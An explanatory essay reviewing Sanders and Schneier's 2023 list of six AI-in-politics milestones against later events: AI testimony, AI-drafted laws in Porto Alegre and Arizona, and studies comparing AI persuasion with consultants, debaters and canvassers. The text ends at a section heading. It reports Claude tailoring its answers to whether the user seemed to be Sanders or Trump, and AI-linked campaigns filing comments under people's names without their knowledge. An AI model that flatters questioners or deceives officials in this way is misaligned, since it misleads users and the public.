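# Six Predicted Milestones for AI in Politics: Nathan E. Sanders and Bruce Schneier's 2023 Essay and What Has Happened Since

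## The 2023 essay and its six milestones

*Six Ways That AI Could Change Politics* is a short essay by Nathan E. Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist. MIT Technology Review published it on 28 July 2023, according to the Berkman Klein Center's page *Nathan Sanders*, and Schneier reposted it on his blog a week later as *Political Milestones for AI*. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was then less than a year old. The essay describes six milestones that would show that AI had begun to drive democratic politics, ranging from a legislature accepting testimony under an AI's own name to an AI getting a policy adopted in several jurisdictions.

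Sanders trained as an astrophysicist, with a doctorate from Harvard, and led data science teams at companies including WarnerMedia. He also held a science policy fellowship in the Massachusetts legislature. According to a speaker's biography from Harvard's Belfer Center, he wrote a bill on the transparency of environmental data that is now state law. He co-founded MAPLE, a platform that helps Massachusetts residents send testimony to their legislators. Schneier became known for his work in cryptography and computer security and teaches public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. In *How AI is changing democracy* (2026), an interview on the Democracy Works podcast, he said he came to politics by studying how computer systems fail and how people hack them. His earlier book *A Hacker's Mind* applied the same thinking to laws and tax codes. The list reflects both careers because testimony, amendments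 and campaign money are all ways an outsider can influence what a political system produces.

Sanders and Schneier wrote that the debate about AI in politics "lacks imagination". They thought people dwelt on three dangers because each had a precedent. Decades of doctored photographs had prepared the public for deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video made with AI. The 2016 US presidential election had prepared people for foreign misinformation. Years of "astroturfing", the use of fake online accounts to simulate support for a policy, had made it easy to picture AI-written opinions drowning out real ones. Sanders and Schneier did not dismiss these dangers, but they thought the focus on them drew attention away from stranger possibilities, some of which would not be bad.

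### Three tests and two exclusions

Sanders and Schneier chose milestones that met three tests. Each had to be meaningful, with real consequences; plausible, so that people could realistically achieve it in the foreseeable future; and observable, so that we could tell when it had happened.

They then used the tests to rule out the two events that most readers would probably have put first. One was AI swaying an election, which they thought would very likely fail the observability test. Elections have many causes, and people still argue about why Donald Trump won in 2016, so nobody is likely to be able to attribute a surprising result to one use of AI. Sanders and Schneier still accepted that such manipulation is a real threat.

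The other was an AI winning office, which they rejected as implausible. They wrote that an AI could imitate a politician's media presence and that virtual politicians had already received votes, for example in Russia. But they expected voters and the legal establishment to accept AI assistance long before they accepted a non-human official. A later case fits that judgement. In its review of their 2025 book, *How Artificial Intelligence Is Rewiring Democracy*, Christianity Today described a human candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, who promised in 2024 to leave all his decisions to an AI. He came fourth with 3 percent of the vote.

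### The six milestones

Sanders and Schneier described the first three milestones as "on the cusp of reality": existing technology could manage them and people had already laid the groundwork. They put the other three under the heading of "more futuristic" achievements. In the essay's numbering, they are:

1. A legislature or agency accepts testimony or a comment that an AI generated and that names the AI as its author. (An "own-name submission", for short.)
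2. A legislature adopts the first novel amendment to a bill that AI has written. The authors expected this to come through microlegislation, meaning a small change to a law or bill, tuned to serve a particular interest.
3. AI-generated political messages outscore the recommendations of campaign consultants in a message test, a survey that shows people different wordings of a message and compares their responses.
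4. An AI creates a political party with its own platform, and the party attracts human candidates who win elections.
5. An AI autonomously makes a profit and contributes money to political campaigns.
6. An AI achieves a coordinated policy outcome across multiple jurisdictions.

Several of these milestones are narrower than they look. For #1, the testimony must appear under the AI's own name, and a governing body must treat the AI as the source of a legitimate point of view. Testimony that an AI only drafted would prove little. Legislators had already introduced bills drafted with ChatGPT by mid-2023, many of them stunts in Sanders and Schneier's view, and AI was going to help with a large share of all writing anyway. The closest precedent they had was a letter that The New York Times printed under ChatGPT's name, in reply to one of their own opinion pieces.

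In #2, "amendment to a bill written by AI" could mean that the AI wrote the bill, though the discussion of microlegislation makes it fairly clear that Sanders and Schneier meant the amendment. They also did not say what makes an amendment "novel". For #3, they did not specify whether the test must take place in a real campaign, who the consultants should be, or how large a margin counts as outscoring them. A generous reader and a strict one could therefore disagree about whether an event qualifies.

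Each of the futuristic milestones would require an AI to complete a series of steps. For #4, it would need to work out a platform, register the party, collect signatures to get on the ballot, recruit candidates and see them elected. Sanders and Schneier saw the Danish Synthetic Party of 2022 as a big step towards this, although it failed to gather enough signatures. For #5, an AI would have to earn money as well as donate it. It might invest seed money from a human or start a business, and Sanders and Schneier pointed to early experiments with AI agents, systems that take a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. They also suggested that an AI could persuade people to donate to a cause, but that is fundraising, and the milestone's title requires profit.

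Milestone #6 addresses the problem that ruled out swaying an election as a milestone, which is the difficulty of showing that AI caused the result. A single new law can have many causes, such as a charismatic sponsor or a shift in circumstances. If the same AI gets the same result in many places at once, its influence is easier to demonstrate. The AI could use the ordinary tools of advocacy: making the case online, lobbying policymakers, drafting legislation and spending money.

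Within days of the repost, readers of Schneier's blog questioned how independent the AI would have to be. Chelloveck objected that the milestones presuppose an AI that can act without a human prompting it, and thought that was a long way off. Gert-Jan argued that a person or corporation is always legally responsible for a machine. Sanders and Schneier had already conceded a good part of this in the essay. Under #4, the AI may work through hired help such as a consultant or a law firm. Under #5, it would probably need humans registered as officers of a political committee. Under #6, humans may give it the goal, since the essay does not assume that an AI has desires of its own. Agency hardly matters for #3, where the message only has to test well. The objection has most force against #1, which requires a public body to treat the AI as an author, and against the word "autonomously" in #5.

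### Scoring a list without dates

Sanders and Schneier gave no dates or probabilities for the milestones. They wrote that all six felt achievable, "very possibly in the near future". Milestone #1 is the only one they said "won't take long".

This makes the list hard to grade as a forecast. If they had given #4 a 20 percent chance of happening by the end of 2026, for example, a reader could compare that number with the outcome, and six such numbers would provide at least a little evidence about their judgement. Without them, a milestone's absence in December 2026, three years and four months after the essay, contradicts nothing they wrote, except possibly for #1, where the reader still has to decide how long "long" is. A reader can still check whether each event has happened on the terms they set, and whether the three near-term milestones arrived before the three futuristic ones, as the split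 implies.

Sanders and Schneier wrote that the greatest challenge for most of their milestones is observability, or whether anyone would notice when one was reached. A consultant whose ideas lose to an AI has no reason to publicise it, and neither has the campaign. Donors already use "dark money", political spending whose source is secret, to stay anonymous, and an AI donor could do the same. Sanders and Schneier expected to learn of some milestones only indirectly, for instance by watching campaign money move to AI-based consultancies.

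This is awkward, because observability was one of their own three tests and they had just used it to exclude election-swaying. The choice could be defended on the grounds that a message test or a donation is a definite event that somebody knows about, even if the public does not, whereas nobody may know what decided an election. That seems right, and it means that silence about #3 or #5 is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Silence is stronger evidence for #4, since parties and election results are public. *The Apocalypse That Wasn’t* (2024), their review of the following year's elections, describes the same secrecy. Campaigns used AI largely out of sight, and consultants were "cagey about what really works".

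### "We need not fear these milestones"

Sanders and Schneier wrote at the end of the essay that "we need not fear these milestones". They reasoned that a new platform that wins public support is neutral in itself and may lead to good or bad policy. They were more concerned about milestone #2, microlegislation. They warned that it often passes by stealth and can harm the public, and they saw it as an easy opening for generative AI, which would face heavy scrutiny elsewhere.

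No prominent critic seems to have challenged the essay directly, but reviewers did challenge the book that followed. In October 2025, MIT Press published Schneier and Sanders's *Rewiring Democracy*, a survey of how AI could change campaigns, lawmaking, administration, courts and citizenship. The blurb on Schneier's website describes the book as "advisedly optimistic". Even the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, in his endorsement on the book's Penguin Random House page, describes Schneier and Sanders as "more optimistic than I am".

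The review *Rewiring Democracy Offers a Nuanced Examination of AI's Impact* says that the book's "optimism sometimes outpaces its realism", and gives as an example its hope of overturning *Citizens United*, the US Supreme Court ruling that freed corporate political spending. *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* objects that Schneier and Sanders list AI products without asking how well the products perform. It also cites their concession that AI "especially benefits those with the most resources", and argues that this suggests AI-assisted lawmaking would give more power to those who already have it.

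Virginia Eubanks, who wrote *Automating Inequality* about automated decisions on public benefits, reviewed the book for Nature in *AI Has a Democracy Problem* (2025). She attacked its premise that democracy is an information system that turns individual preferences into policy. People form their preferences while governing together, she argued, so a system that only collects and processes preferences leaves out much of what democracy does. At another time the book's outlook might be "excusable over-optimism", she wrote, but with democracies in retreat she found the premise dangerous. In a friendlier review, Robert Diab counted the book's "guarded optimism" among its main virtues. He still thought it understated the risk to legitimacy, since people accept a court's judgment partly because human beings made it.

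Eubanks's argument also applies to the 2023 essay. Sanders and Schneier called a successful AI-made platform neutral because the policies it leads to could be good or bad, which judges the platform only by its policies. If citizens gain something from arguing their way to a platform, a party loses something when an AI calculates one for them, even if the policies are good. Whether "need not fear" is justified depends a good deal on how much weight one gives that loss.

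Sanders and Schneier gave most of their answer before the reviews appeared. In September 2025, Schneier wrote on his blog that "a little optimism is necessary" to discuss how a technology might change society, since people cannot steer towards a future they have not imagined. *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, which he and Sanders published in October 2025, contains the fullest version of their answer. They wrote that audiences often ask them to speak for the AI optimists, although they spend most of their time writing about the need to reform how companies develop AI. They worried that critics who see the technology as a lost cause will "sit out" the decisions that shape it. Schneier made the same point that month at Data & Society's event *A Roadmap for Rewiring Democracy in the Age of AI*.

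This is a decent reason to write hopefully, but it does not show that the hopeful outcomes are likely. Nor does it answer Eubanks's objection, since Schneier still defined democracy as an information system in the Democracy Works interview of January 2026. Since the reviews, he has stressed that AI adds to the power of whoever uses it, democrats and autocrats alike, as he put it in the Harvard Gazette's *What if we used AI to strengthen democracy?* (2026). In a mid-2026 podcast, the Ash Center's *An Optimistic Take on AI and Democracy*, he said that "doom and gloom" bothers him as much as utopianism.

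Schneier's tone has nevertheless become more pessimistic. In *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* (2026), posted on 30 November, he wrote that he could give an "equally detailed description" of how AI could diminish democracy, and that large technology companies probably have the most influence on the outcome. Three months earlier, he and Sanders had published a Guardian article headlined "AI is hurting US politics".

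Neither Sanders nor Schneier appears to have published an assessment of the 2023 predictions. The Berkman Klein Center lists dozens of Sanders's articles up to September 2026, most of them written with Schneier, and no title or summary there indicates one. Schneier published a different list within months, *Ten Ways AI Will Change Democracy* (2023). The pair's review of the 2024 elections does not mention the milestones, and neither does their forecast for 2025, *Algorithms Are Coming for Democracy* (2024). The closest they came was a list of AI "firsts" in politics that they gave the Next Big Idea Club, a book-recommendation service, when their own book came out. It includes the Danish party and a Brazilian law written by AI, which resemble milestones #4 and #2, but they did not connect either to the 2023 predictions.

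## Testimony and laws written by AI

Milestones #1 and #2 are about the testimony a public body hears and the laws it passes. News reports have described several cases that fell just short of these milestones as firsts, so it is important to check exactly which conditions each case meets.

### Milestone #1: an AI's own testimony

Milestone #1 requires that an AI generate the testimony or comment, that the submission carry the AI's name, and that a legislature or agency accept it. Sanders and Schneier added the name requirement to keep the milestone from being trivial. Acceptance is the hardest condition to judge. *Six Ways That AI Could Change Politics* uses it to mean treating the AI's view as legitimate, so a clerk filing the document would not be enough.

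On 11 October 2022, nine months before the essay, the UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee came close to the testimony milestone. It took evidence from Ai-Da, a humanoid robot that paints and talks, and from Aidan Meller, who directs the project. A language model generated Ai-Da's answers. Meller had asked for the questions in advance because the model gave better answers when it had more time.

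The Communications and Digital Committee's transcript, *A creative future* (2022), lists Ai-Da under "Witnesses" beside Meller, with a footnote. But the chair, Baroness Stowell, ruled that Ai-Da "is providing evidence but is not a witness in its own right". She said it did not have the same status as a human and that Meller was "ultimately responsible for the statements it makes".

The committee heard AI-generated answers and recorded them under the AI's name, but the chair refused the kind of acceptance Sanders and Schneier later asked for. Meller wasn't pressing for it either, and described Ai-Da as a contemporary art project meant to provoke debate about technology.

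The closest case was a hearing in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, on 7 February 2024, six months after the essay. The agenda for the PA House Republican Policy Committee's *Navigating the Future of AI* (2024) listed ChatGPT for a twenty-minute slot ahead of an academic, a technology lobbyist and an IBM vice president. ChatGPT also had a printed biography, which it had generated. Staff told ChatGPT in a prompt that it was testifying at the hearing and asked it to introduce itself and explain current AI in under two minutes.

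At a hearing of the Pennsylvania House Republican Policy Committee on February 7, 2024, twelve Republican legislators heard testimony from ChatGPT on a laptop with a "ChatGPT" name card beside it, according to Wilson (2024), in *Pa. GOP lawmakers hear from ChatGTP as they consider laws*. A research assistant typed in the prompts and read the replies aloud. GovTech's *Artificial Intelligence Testifies at Pennsylvania House Hearing* (2024) recounts that the chairman asked how the state could attract manufacturing jobs, and others asked how to regulate AI. Someone also asked who would win the Super Bowl, and the staff's packet included a sample question about growing tomatoes to show ChatGPT's range. ChatGPT also wrote the committee's published recap, *February 7, 2024 Policy Hearing Takeaways* (2024), which begins with ChatGPT's testimony.

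An AI generated this testimony and gave it under its own name, as the milestone requires. The staff's prompts don't seem disqualifying, since committees also tell human witnesses what to talk about. It is more doubtful that a legislature accepted the testimony. The committee is an arm of the Republican caucus, not a standing committee of the House, and it does not send bills to the floor. Democrats held a separate hearing a week later. Sanders and Schneier wrote of "testimony on legislation", but no bill was under discussion. The event was also partly a demonstration of a new product. Still, elected legislators put an AI on the agenda under its own name and asked for its views on policy, which is much more than the Lords committee allowed Ai-Da.

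Senator Bernie Sanders's interview with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, is further from the milestone. No committee had called Claude to testify, so no legislature accepted any testimony from it. IBTimes UK reported that Sanders posted the nine-minute video on his YouTube channel on 19 March 2026 and used it to argue that technology companies' political spending had blocked meaningful regulation.

The interview did expose a problem that a real committee would face. If an AI's position depends on the questioner, it is hard to see whose perspective the committee would be accepting. Claude reversed its position when the senator pushed back on an answer. Critics then found that its answers depended on who seemed to be asking. According to Gizmodo, Claude concedes that companies collect massive amounts of data when a user claims to be Sanders, and plays this down when the user claims to be Donald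 Trump. Schneier (2026), in *Sen. Sanders Talks to Claude About AI and Privacy*, wrote that Claude was "actually pretty good on the issues". A reader, Chris Devers, asked in reply what it would have told an equally prominent politician from the other side.

### Comments to US agencies

Commenting to a federal agency looks like an easier route because members of the public can file comments online, but AI faces legal and practical obstacles. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how US agencies make rules, requires agencies to give "interested persons" a chance to submit written views. Its definition of a person covers individuals, partnerships, corporations, associations and other organisations, but does not mention software. A few states have also passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Regulations.gov, the website that takes comments for most federal agencies, checks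 that the submitter is human.

Neither obstacle seems decisive. The Act determines whom an agency has to hear, but it doesn't stop the agency from reading other submissions. A person could pass the website's check and then file a comment that names an AI as its author. That would satisfy the milestone's condition on the name, which doesn't depend on who submits the comment.

At least one AI agent has drafted a comment to a government agency. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on the security of AI agents and promised to post every relevant one "without change or redaction" (NIST, 2026). *Response to NIST RFI on AI Agent Security*, a draft reply by Extra Small, appeared on the website of an agent that runs on the OpenClaw platform. The draft introduces its author as "an autonomous AI agent" and as the subject of the proposed standards. A note in Chinese at the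 top says that it needs approval from "D", apparently the agent's creator, before submission. There is no confirmation that D approved it or that anyone filed it.

No case was found of an AI submitting a comment to an agency under its own name, but one could easily have gone unnoticed among the millions of comments in federal dockets. Even if NIST did receive and post Extra Small's comment, that would be little evidence that the agency considered an AI's perspective legitimate, because its policy is to post everything relevant.

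### When the comments carry people's names

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7–5 against rules that would have charged fees on gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. The district regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in Southern California. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 opposing these rules.

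In an investigation republished by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, the Los Angeles Times traced the comments to CiviClick, a Washington company that markets an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. He did not tell the newspaper who paid for the campaign.

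The district's staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the comments. Only five replied, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Two had sent their letters, and three knew nothing about the letters sent in their names. Staff also found an email thanking the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. State legislators called for an investigation in March 2026, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, which had supported the rules.

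CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that the company used AI in this campaign but confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. He had earlier said the volume came from contacting more than half a million people. Despite the headline on the republished article, the Los Angeles Times reporters wrote that it was "not clear" how the campaign had used AI.

I give more weight to the three disavowals than to the AI label, but five replies are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were false.

 

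It is also unclear whether the comments decided the vote. Klink said almost 40 local governments had also opposed the rules, and the Trump administration's US attorney had warned the board to expect a legal challenge.

Whatever CiviClick did, the dispute suggests why AI comments are so rarely submitted under the AI's own name. Officials pay attention to comments largely because they come from people the rule will affect, so a campaign that wants to influence officials has much more reason to collect constituents' names than to use an AI's.

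Milestone #1, as worded, is not known to have been met. The Pennsylvania hearing justifies a verdict of "met in a weaker form", because an AI testified under its own name before legislators, although not before a body that acts for the legislature. Sanders and Schneier wrote that this milestone "won't take long". They were right about a demonstration, but more than three years later there is still no known case of the formal acceptance they had in mind.

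### Milestone #2: what counts as an AI's amendment

The political scientist Amy McKay coined the term "microlegislation". She studied the amendments that US senators proposed to the Affordable Care Act and matched some of them to lobbyists' requests. Sanders and Schneier thought writing microlegislation would suit an AI because the change is small and the instruction is clear. Their definition covers changes to "existing laws or bills", although the milestone refers only to an amendment to a bill.

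On a strict reading of the milestone, "written by AI" requires at least that the AI produce the operative wording, and arguably some of the policy too, since an AI that only phrases a human's instructions is closer to a secretary than an author. "Novel" should exclude text copied from another jurisdiction's laws, a common drafting practice. An "amendment to a bill", in the procedural sense, is a change that legislators vote to make while the bill is pending.

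### Porto Alegre's water meters

The best-known candidate is an ordinance from Porto Alegre, a city in southern Brazil. In June 2023, seven weeks before the essay appeared, the councillor Ramiro Rosário used a 289-character prompt to ask ChatGPT for a municipal bill that would stop the water department from charging property owners to replace stolen meters. ChatGPT returned eight articles and a written justification. According to To Vima's *The City That's Trying to Replace Politicians With Computers*, Rosário chose a dull subject because he expected it to pass easily.

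According to a document from the Câmara de Vereadores de Porto Alegre, the city council, Rosário's office pasted ChatGPT's text unedited into the council's system on 7 June. The drafting staff then noticed that the justification broke off before the end because the chatbot had reached its length limit, and the office had ChatGPT write a shorter one. The Brasilians' headline, *Porto Alegre Passes Law 100% Written by ChatGPT*, is typical of later coverage and simpler than the council's account.

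The staff then reworded the articles, deleted a provision that let the water department issue further rules, and turned most of the rest into a single new article of a 1987 law on water and sewerage. They left the justification unchanged. The bill as filed, Rosário's *Projeto de Lei Complementar* (2023), already included these changes, so the councillors never voted on ChatGPT's original articles. The mayor signed the staff's version on 23 November, as the Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar nº 993* (2023) shows.

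Most of the substance of ChatGPT's draft survived, including two ideas that Rosário said had never occurred to him: the department has 30 days to replace a stolen meter, and if it misses that deadline, it cannot charge for water during the period without a meter. These ideas are the best evidence that ChatGPT did more than phrase his request. They may not have been new, however. In Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024), Rosário defended the experiment by saying that councillors copy similar laws from other cities and that ChatGPT did the same thing "in its own way".

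Rosário was the only one of the council's 36 members who knew about ChatGPT's role when the council approved the bill unanimously in October. Six days after the law took effect, he announced what he had done. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fox News, that if he had revealed it earlier, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote". The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, called it a "dangerous precedent", but after reading more about the subject he decided that it was going to be a trend.

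ChatGPT wrote the Porto Alegre ordinance as a free-standing law, and human staff converted it into an amendment to an existing law. That change brought it closer to the milestone and fits Sanders and Schneier's definition of microlegislation, but the milestone calls for an amendment to a bill. Sanders and Schneier also expected microlegislation to hide who benefits, whereas in Porto Alegre the beneficiaries were obvious and Rosário hid ChatGPT's authorship.

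### Arizona's definition of a deepfake

A 2024 Arizona law on deepfakes comes closer in one respect. Alexander Kolodin, a Republican state representative, struggled with the technical definition while writing the bill. He told NBC News that he uploaded his draft to ChatGPT and asked it to add a subparagraph defining the term. Several human lawyers reviewed the result, according to KJZZ's *An Arizona law regulating AI was crafted with the use of AI* (2024). Kolodin later said that ChatGPT's portion was among the least amended in the bill.

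Both chambers passed the bill unanimously and the governor signed it, as Scottish Legal News' *And finally… fake it 'til you make it* reported. Like Rosário, Kolodin kept ChatGPT's role quiet until then; he said he wanted it to be a surprise.

The Arizona case is closer in form to an amendment than Porto Alegre's, because ChatGPT added a provision to someone else's bill. But Kolodin was still drafting the bill, so the legislature never adopted the subparagraph as an amendment. The policy was also his, and Porto Alegre is the stronger example of AI authorship. Its contribution in Arizona was a definition, which can matter a great deal in court, but there is no sign that ChatGPT chose the wording to benefit anyone.

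### From small changes to complex laws

In January 2025, Sanders and Schneier made a larger prediction in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that AI will write complex laws. They reasoned that legislators want to pass more detailed statutes but lack the staff to draft them, and that AI could add that capacity cheaply. They also argued that Congress has a new reason to settle details it used to leave to agencies, because in 2024 the US Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. They expected AI to shift power from the executive to the legislature as a result.

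Executive branches have been adopting the same tools, which complicates that forecast. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to help write and revise its laws. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reported that by August, former federal officials were warning that courts might overturn actions that agencies had taken with AI. An agency must explain its reasons for a rule and respond to significant comments, and it may struggle to do either if its staff did not work through the choices themselves.

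Routine use of AI makes milestone #2 more likely and harder to observe. In early 2023, the Massachusetts senator Barry Finegold made news by saying that ChatGPT had produced "70 percent" of what he needed for a bill. An office that uses AI every day has no reason to announce which clauses came from it. The public knows about the Brazilian and Arizonan cases only because Rosário and Kolodin wanted the attention, and a legislator slipping in a favour for a lobbyist would not want any.

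Milestone #2 is a legislature adopting a novel, AI-written amendment to a pending bill. There is no public case of this, though it may well have happened by now. Porto Alegre's ordinance met a weaker form of the milestone within four months of the essay, and Arizona's definition is a more modest second example.

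## AI-written campaign messages compared with consultants' work

Milestone #3 requires AI-generated political messages to outscore campaign consultants' recommendations in a message test. Campaigns rarely publish their tests, so most of the evidence comes from academics, few of whom have compared AI with consultants.

### How a message test works

Suppose a candidate wants a new bus line and has two messages arguing for it, one written by a consultant and one by an AI. A polling firm recruits 3,000 voters and randomly assigns them to three groups of 1,000. One group reads the consultant's message, another reads the AI's, and a control group reads something unrelated, such as a paragraph about gardening. The firm then asks everyone whether they support the bus line. If support is 50 percent in the control group, 53 percent among those who read the consultant's message, and 55 percent among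 those who read the AI's, then the consultant's message raised support by 3 percentage points and the AI's raised it by 5.

Because the firm assigned people at random, any difference between the groups comes from the messages or from chance. With groups of 1,000, the AI's 2-point lead could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error is more than 4 points. The firm would need nearly 5,000 people per group to distinguish a lead that small from chance, or fewer if it also asked people for their opinion before showing them the messages.

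Campaigns routinely buy this kind of research. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that US campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, which tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 respondents.

The milestone depends on how much an AI-written message outperforms a consultant's, so an effect of 5 points over the control group would not satisfy it. Measuring that difference properly requires testing both messages on the same audience.

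Consultants may be worse at predicting which messages work than Sanders and Schneier assumed in *Six Ways That AI Could Change Politics*, which says that an experienced pollster can anticipate effective messages "pretty well". For *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public and people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups to predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues. The professionals did no better than the public, and both groups were "barely better than chance", as quoted in Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?* Grow Progress sells message tests and concludes that campaigns should run more of them, but the researchers gave the same advice.

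So a consultant who chooses among several drafts by instinct is close to picking at random. But the study measured only prediction, and a consultant could write good messages without knowing which is best.

### Tests against consultants' own messages

The closest published comparison took place in late 2023, a few months after the essay. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, recruited eight consultants with experience in political messaging strategy. They asked the consultants and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to write persuasive messages of under 200 words on both sides of vaccine mandates, deportations and whether US elections are rigged. There were 4,955 participants, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. All except the control group read three messages before rating their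 agreement.

On average, GPT-4's messages beat the consultants' by 3.0 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for a statement and by 2.4 points when arguing against one. Those averages alone would meet the milestone, but GPT-4 clearly won only when arguing the right-wing positions that elections are rigged, that deportations are a good solution and that vaccine mandates are a bad one, where it led by 3.4 to 6.3 points. On the three left-wing positions, the gap was at most 1.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

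All eight consultants were Democrats. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether they had put less effort into the right-wing messages and found that those messages were about as long as the others, but people may be worse at arguing for positions they reject. The consultants' party matters because the milestone is about what consultants recommend, and a Democratic consultant would not recommend telling voters that elections are rigged. When the consultants wrote messages they might have advised a client to use, those messages tied with GPT-4's. The consultants also worked in an unfamiliar format, without the colleagues and weeks of development that a campaign might give them.

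Matching professionals was an improvement on the year before, when AI had only matched laypeople. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022. Messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 raised support for policies such as a smoking ban by about 2 to 4 points on a 101-point scale. Laypeople's messages, which were included in two of the experiments, did about as well.

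No one seems to have repeated the consultant experiment with newer models. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) compared 720 single messages from 24 models and found diminishing returns from model size, which is one reason to doubt that the models of 2026 would easily beat consultants. However, newer models differ from older ones in more than size.

An industry trial in August 2024 was closer to campaign practice. Higher Ground Labs, which invests in technology for Democratic campaigns, asked established agencies to make short video and image ads about abortion to influence the presidential vote. Campaigns & Elections' *Fear Not Humans, AI Is Not Here for Your Campaign Job* reports budgets of $7,500 for a video and $1,000 for an image. The agencies worked at four levels of AI use, and the trial tested the 15 ads and a placebo on 37,867 adults in 11 battleground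 states.

According to Campaigns & Elections, the most persuasive ads were those that AI generated and a human only reviewed at the end. That result would count for the milestone, which doesn't require the AI to work alone. But Higher Ground Labs' *AI and Political Ad Content* (2024) says only that AI-assisted ads can do as well as human-made ones, "but not consistently", and describes the best results as "on par" with the industry's best human work. There were fewer than four ads per level on average, and teams with more AI expertise did better, so the ranking may partly reflect which agency made which ad. Higher Ground Labs also has a commercial interest in campaigns adopting AI.

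No published test from 2026 seems to compare AI-made political ads with consultants' ads, and tests of commercial ads have produced conflicting results. The polling firm Ipsos and two Syracuse academics tested 20 ads for 10 brands on 3,000 Americans. According to Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026), the human-made ads did better on predicted short-term sales. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* reports that AI-made ads did better for an outdoor-activities company on Instagram, where the marketers used a system that learned from live results which AI images worked. Commercial advertising is not much like political campaigning, but the contrast suggests that repeated testing may matter more than whether a human or an AI made the first draft.

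### Chatbots against ads, debaters and canvassers

AI has done better in conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports an August 2025 study that compared chatbots with campaign advertising on whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Participants watched a 30- to 60-second ad in favor, watched an unrelated video, or chatted with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4. The ad raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. Grok 4, the least persuasive chatbot, still raised it by 18.8.

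The experiment had 12,988 participants across two issues, but it compared chatbots directly with an ad on only one. A technical fault replaced the ad with a blank page on the second issue, the minimum wage. Chen and colleagues instead used an ad's effect from an earlier study, which they adjusted to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 points for the chatbots. Their follow-up that November tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but did not include an ad.

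It also compares two media. The chatbots typically wrote about 600 words and answered each person's objections, whereas an ad of under a minute has time for perhaps 150 words and can't reply. The result is good evidence that a conversation persuades people more than an ad does, but little evidence that an AI would write a better ad.

Neither of two widely reported papers from December 2025 tested AI directly against human campaigners. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), published in Science, tested 19 models on about 77,000 people in Britain. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, tested chatbots on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Particle.news' *Peer-Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Sway Voters More Than Campaign Ads*, a chatbot supporting Kamala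 Harris moved potential Trump voters about four times as much as a typical ad. But Chen and colleagues point out that the figures for ads came from earlier experiments with different participants, and that the Science paper did not compare AI with human campaigning.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against the toughest human opponents so far. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people each held text conversations with a human or with one of several AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models beat the debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale and beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9.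 In a separate experiment, each participant had a £1 bonus to keep or donate to Save the Children, and Claude raised more than three times as much as canvassers did.

A sample of eight consultants and 18 messages is too small to show whether AI beats the best experts, rather than just the average one. The evidence is much better for conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of 275 laypeople and debaters, and none of the estimates exceeded the AI average. The highest, for a debater who had trained against the AI, was 4 points below it.

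The models wrote about 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, the AI's factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how far people's views moved. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

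A message test removes most of that advantage. The messages are short and usually similar in length, so an AI cannot win by saying five times as much. The 2023 tie with consultants is consistent with the tie with debaters under the length limit, and together they suggest that AI's large wins in conversation are a poor guide to how it would do at milestone #3.

### From a paid survey to a campaign

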